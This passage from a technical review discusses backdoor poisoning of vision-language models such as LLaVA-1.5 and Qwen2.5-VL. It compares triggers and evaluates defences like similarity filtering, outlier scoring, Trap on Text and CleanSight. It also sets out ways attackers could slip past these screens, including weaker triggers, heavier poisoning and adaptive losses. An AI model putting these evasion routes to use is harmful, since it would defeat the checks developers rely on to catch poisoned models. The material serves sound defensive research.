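However, the gap between the two figures depends on more than what the encoder preserves. On LLaVA-1.5, MABA*'s image trigger added 12.8 points for refusal but 94.5 for harmful compliance. The image's features are the same for both goals, so the difference must come from the later modules, the training examples or the fixed wording of the replies. Comparisons between patches are therefore most reliable when the goal is the same.

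### Why Qwen2.5-VL detects ordinary noise

On Qwen2.5-VL, the ordinary patch and its text trigger together produced refusals on 93.6% of inputs, compared with 9.8% for the text alone. The model's encoder therefore preserves a usable trace of the noise. One plausible reason is that Qwen's developers had trained the encoder together with the language model before *BackdoorVLM* froze it, which may have led it to keep small details that are less useful to CLIP.

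Image size could matter just as much. Qwen2.5-VL processes images at close to their original resolution, while LLaVA-1.5 resizes them to 336 pixels. If the benchmark added the patch before resizing, LLaVA-1.5 received a smaller and smoother version of it. The language models and projectors also differ, and a better language model might make more use of an equally faint signal.

The noise patch and VL-Trojan's patch are hard to compare because they differ in both placement and accompanying text triggers. *BackdoorVLM* also doesn't specify which encoder it used to optimize VL-Trojan's patch. If it used CLIP for both victim models, the patch was optimized on an encoder that matches or is closely related to LLaVA-1.5's, but it had to transfer to Qwen2.5-VL's. Poor transfer could then be one reason VL-Trojan's advantage is smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, along with the strong performance of ordinary noise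 on that model.

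## What fixed features offer a defender

An optimized trigger works by moving poisoned images close together in feature space and away from clean images. A defender can search for this separate cluster, so an attacker who wants a trigger that a model can learn from a few dozen examples has to risk making the poisoned images stand out.

Searching for triggers also takes less computation with a frozen encoder, because the developer can compute every embedding once, before tuning starts, and inspect it. With a trainable encoder, a trigger might stand out in the embeddings only after the encoder has learned it.

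### A filter based on similarity

Liang and colleagues propose a filter with two steps, though they did not test it:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of training images, and set aside the images that belong to a very similar pair.
2. Compare the images set aside with the remaining ones, and discard those that have little similarity to them.

The second step is there because clean images can also be very similar to each other. Suppose a dataset has six images. A shows a dog, B shows a kitchen, and both contain the optimized patch. C and D are near-identical photographs of a birthday cake, E shows a street, and F shows a mountain. The similarities below are invented.

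| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| B | | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | | | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| D | | | | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| E | | | | | 0.55 |

The first step, with a cut-off of 0.9, sets aside A, B, C and D. The average similarity to E and F is 0.20 for both A and B, and 0.48 for both C and D. The second step, with a cut-off of 0.3, discards A and B and returns C and D, the two cakes, to the training set.

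The choice of cut-offs would matter a lot on a real dataset, and Liang and colleagues suggest no values. Their description dataset has about 23,200 images, which make 269 million pairs, and only 6,670 of those pairs would consist of two poisoned images.

An attacker might also get past the first step by optimizing only for separation. In tests on OpenFlamingo, leaving out the clustering loss lowered the attack success rate on COCO by only about eight points. Triggered images might still cluster without that loss, since they all contain the same patch, but Liang and colleagues don't report the similarities needed to check.

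### Screening for outliers

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested a related way to screen training data. Their method looks for images in sparsely populated parts of feature space. For an image q, let d(q) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in a random batch. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours:

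$$SLOF(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d(q)}{d(o)}$$

Suppose k is 16 and a batch of 1,024 images contains one poisoned image, so its 16 nearest neighbours are all clean. If d is 1.2 for the poisoned image and 0.8 for each neighbour, the poisoned image's score is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If the batch instead contains 100 images with the same trigger, the 16 nearest neighbours of each are probably also poisoned. Then d might be about 0.2 for all of them, giving each a score of about 1, which is typical of a clean image.

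Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on poisoned web data, then used the resulting encoders to score the same data for poisoned images. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. When a patch trigger appeared in 0.01% of the data, a refined version of the score had an AUC of 0.999 with a ResNet-50 encoder. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data and retraining lowered the attack success rate to below 1% for most triggers.

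These encoders had learned the triggers, so the results don't show that an ordinary patch would stand out in a frozen encoder. As the poisoning rate rose, the distance from poisoned images to their k-th neighbour also shrank sharply, although Huang and colleagues report that detection still worked at rates up to 10%.

Wang and colleagues ran this detector on data poisoned with four optimized triggers at once. Its AUC was 0.79 for VL-Trojan and 0.69 for MTAttack. They then removed the most suspicious examples before tuning. The table shows the ASR in per cent, with the target confusion rate (the share of wrong targets) in brackets.

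| Share of data removed | VL-Trojan | MTAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.18 (7.73) | 98.13 (1.85) |
| 5% | 92.33 (7.65) | 97.75 (2.25) |
| 10% | 88.10 (11.78) | 98.10 (1.85) |
| 20% | 63.70 (36.20) | 96.80 (3.20) |

Screening out 20% of the data made the model confuse VL-Trojan's triggers but did not remove the backdoor. The resulting 28-point fall in ASR overstates the protection, because the two figures in each cell still add up to at least 99.8%, meaning nearly every triggered image produced one of the attacker's outputs.

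The test was also hard for this detector because Wang and colleagues used 800 poisoned images for each trigger, and a search for isolated images works poorly on large groups. MTAttack pulls each group towards a single centre, which may be why its AUC is lower. If the unknown poisoning rate was above 20%, even a perfect ranking would have left some poisoned images in place. The similarity filter looks for tight groups and might do better, but Wang and colleagues did not try it. They also did not design MTAttack's triggers to evade screening.

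### Innocent clusters and quieter triggers

Ordinary datasets contain tight, isolated groups of images that no attacker put there. When Huang and colleagues screened a public collection of captioned web images that nobody had deliberately poisoned, the top-ranked images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption.

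The cakes may not be an ordinary false alarm. Huang and colleagues computed a patch that made their own CLIP model classify 92.38% of test images as the cake, and they take this as evidence of an accidental backdoor. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an optimized patch can often make a clean model misclassify images too.

Instruction data has other sources of duplicates. VQAv2, for example, has about 1.1 million questions on 204,000 images, so each image appears with more than five questions on average. A defender would have to merge these copies before looking for similar pairs. Scanned receipts in a dataset of holiday photographs would be harder to handle, because they resemble one another but little else in the dataset. Checking the responses could help, since a group of receipts should have varied answers, while a group of unrelated scenes with the same answer is suspicious.

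Images with some triggers may not form an isolated group. In a clean CLIP model, the features of photographs with a blended trigger stayed fairly close to those of the originals, yet LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder, learned such a trigger easily.

An attacker can also choose a weaker trigger and poison more examples. In the earlier toy calculation, a distinct trigger moved an embedding by 1.26. A trigger that moved it half as far, by 0.63, would leave it with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original, compared with 0.5 for two unrelated photographs. In the first training step of the linear readout, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 1% would make up for the smaller shift. A filter for distant images would then be much less likely to catch the poisoned examples.

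A weaker trigger can also be less visible, and MTAttack's ASR fell only slightly when its pixel budget shrank. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the smaller budget made the poisoned data harder to detect.

### Altering images before encoding

Liang and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the images or transforming them before encoding, so that a poisoned image no longer has the same embedding in every epoch. They did not test this either.

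Random cropping could weaken a patch trigger. If half the crops cut off the patch, the average shift in the features is about half as large. Those crops also pair ordinary-looking images with the target label, "banana", so the model learns nothing about the trigger from them. Cropping can't remove a trigger that covers the whole image.

Wang and colleagues tested blurring, random cropping and JPEG compression on all the training images for LLaVA-1.5, again with four triggers. Their adaptive attacker applied the same alterations while optimizing MTAttack's triggers. It is unclear whether VL-Trojan's triggers were optimized this way. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the target confusion rate in brackets.

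| Alteration | Blended | VL-Trojan | MTAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.35 (7.43) | 92.18 (7.73) | 98.13 (1.85) |
| Blurring | 92.40 (7.48) | 70.43 (29.35) | 97.43 (2.58) |
| Random cropping | 90.73 (9.10) | 32.70 (66.93) | 95.45 (4.55) |
| JPEG compression | 91.40 (8.33) | 35.10 (62.93) | 96.43 (3.58) |

VL-Trojan's triggers still produced one of the four targets on at least 98% of images after cropping and compression, even though these alterations seem to defeat the attack. A single-target attack would have only one trigger, so the model couldn't confuse it with another, and the alterations might barely have affected it.

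Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor after training by fine-tuning a poisoned Qwen2.5-VL on clean examples. This defence changes the model's parameters and does not inspect features. MTAttack's attack success rate stayed above 80%, even with twice as much clean data as in the poisoning run.

### Scrambling the question

Other defences look for a backdoor in the language model's behaviour while the model is in use. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) considers a company that tunes models on data uploaded by customers, one of whom may be an attacker.

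Their method, Trap on Text, uses the fact that a backdoored model largely ignores the question once it detects an image trigger. The provider runs the model on the user's input, then runs it again with every token of the question replaced by a random one. Two signs indicate a trigger:

- The two answers share a phrase of at least a set length.
- The model is about equally confident in both answers, as measured by the entropy of its word probabilities.

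A clean model should answer a meaningless question differently and with lower confidence. The method requires word probabilities and a second run of the model, but not clean reference data or access to the model's parameters.

Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, which they tuned with LoRA on two question-answering datasets. They poisoned 10% of the examples with a patch or a blended image to make the model refuse to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 91% and 100% without a defence and at most 0.30% with Trap on Text, which left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. When they poisoned only 1% of the examples, the ASR with the defence on one dataset was 4.77% for the patch and 1.67% for the blended image.

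Trap on Text was also tested against two adaptive attacks. One varied the wording of the refusal, which makes shared phrases less likely. Trap on Text still reduced the attack's success rate from 97.67% to 3.78% for the patch trigger, and from 99.31% to 4.54% for the blended image. The other attack required a trigger word in the question as well as an image trigger. This was a weak test because the attack worked on only 32.02% and 21.76% of inputs before the defence was applied.

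Rong and colleagues did not test optimized triggers. Their method doesn't examine encoder features, so an unusual embedding would neither directly expose a trigger nor hide it. The attacker's choice of output may matter more, because the method flags answers that stay the same when the question is scrambled. A backdoored model can refuse regardless of the question, but if it should write "banana" only when asked about a car, its output has to depend on the question. Scrambling the question would then change the triggered answer too, and the method could misclassify it as clean. Captioning may cause the opposite error, since a clean model might describe the picture whatever the prompt contains.

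### Removing the tokens that attract attention

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSight, which examines the language model's attention. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes when the model processes another. In the backdoored models, a trigger drew attention away from the question and towards the image, mostly to the tokens containing the trigger. Rong and colleagues saw a similar shift in LLaVA.

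For each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer), CleanSight computes

$$S = \frac{\text{attention to visual tokens}}{\text{attention to question tokens}}$$

Suppose an attention head gives 0.1 of its attention to the image and 0.2 to the question on a clean input, for a ratio of 0.5. If a trigger changes these to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 3. CleanSight standardizes the ratios from three middle layers against 200 clean examples and combines them into one distance. It flags an input whose distance exceeds that of 99% of the clean examples. It then blocks attention to the image tokens that received too much, and the model answers using the rest.

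In their main experiments, which are close to the setting of the bottleneck argument, Zhang and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.5 and trained only the projector. The projector has to turn a patch's few tokens into vectors that strongly influence an unchanged language model, which may explain why those tokens attract so much attention.

The attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs without a defence, and on at most 4.74% with CleanSight. Altering the pixels at test time usually worked far less well. For example, blurring left the patch attack's success rate on VQAv2 at 100%. Clean performance mostly held up, but with the VLOOD attack on OK-VQA, the score on clean questions fell from 66.54 to 53.26.

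The supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* adds three adaptive attacks, a stronger test than the one by Rong and colleagues. In these attacks, the attacker controls the training loss and penalizes high attention ratios, unusual distances or uneven attention across the image. The highest attack success rate after the defense was 7.4%.

None of these attacks used a trigger optimized to separate and cluster features. CleanSight might still detect such a trigger, since the language model has to use the trigger's tokens somehow, but this needs testing. The method also relies on image and question tokens sharing one sequence, so the ratio would have to be redefined for OpenFlamingo, which has separate cross-attention modules.

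### Whether freezing is itself a defence

Freezing a clean encoder can make a small, unoptimized patch harder to learn, but it is not a reliable defence against backdoors in the model as a whole. Attackers can get past it with an optimized or blended trigger, or by poisoning more data.

The CleanSight supplement also has evidence that an ordinary patch may need very few examples. The table gives the attack success rate (in per cent) without a defence, for LLaVA-1.5 trained on 3,000 examples. ISSBA's hidden pattern differs from image to image.

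| Poisoned examples | Patch | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (50%) | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| 300 (10%) | 98.8 | 92.6 | 37.1 |
| 30 (1%) | 100 | 87.5 | 57.0 |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thirty examples were enough for the model to learn the patch trigger, although the encoder and the language model were both frozen. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 examples with a patch of the same width produced no refusals. The patch here was always in the upper left, whereas the one in *BackdoorVLM* changed position. The training set here was also much smaller, and only the projector was trainable. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so a developer can't count on freezing to block even a simple patch at a poisoning rate of 1%. The failure with three examples is weak evidence about freezing, because three might be too few for a trainable encoder as well.

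Freezing a public encoder also helps an attacker who optimizes the trigger, because the attacker's downloaded copy still matches the developer's encoder after tuning. If the developer trained the encoder, its features could drift and weaken the trigger, but the encoder might also learn to amplify it. Liang and colleagues did not test their optimized patch with a trainable encoder, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.
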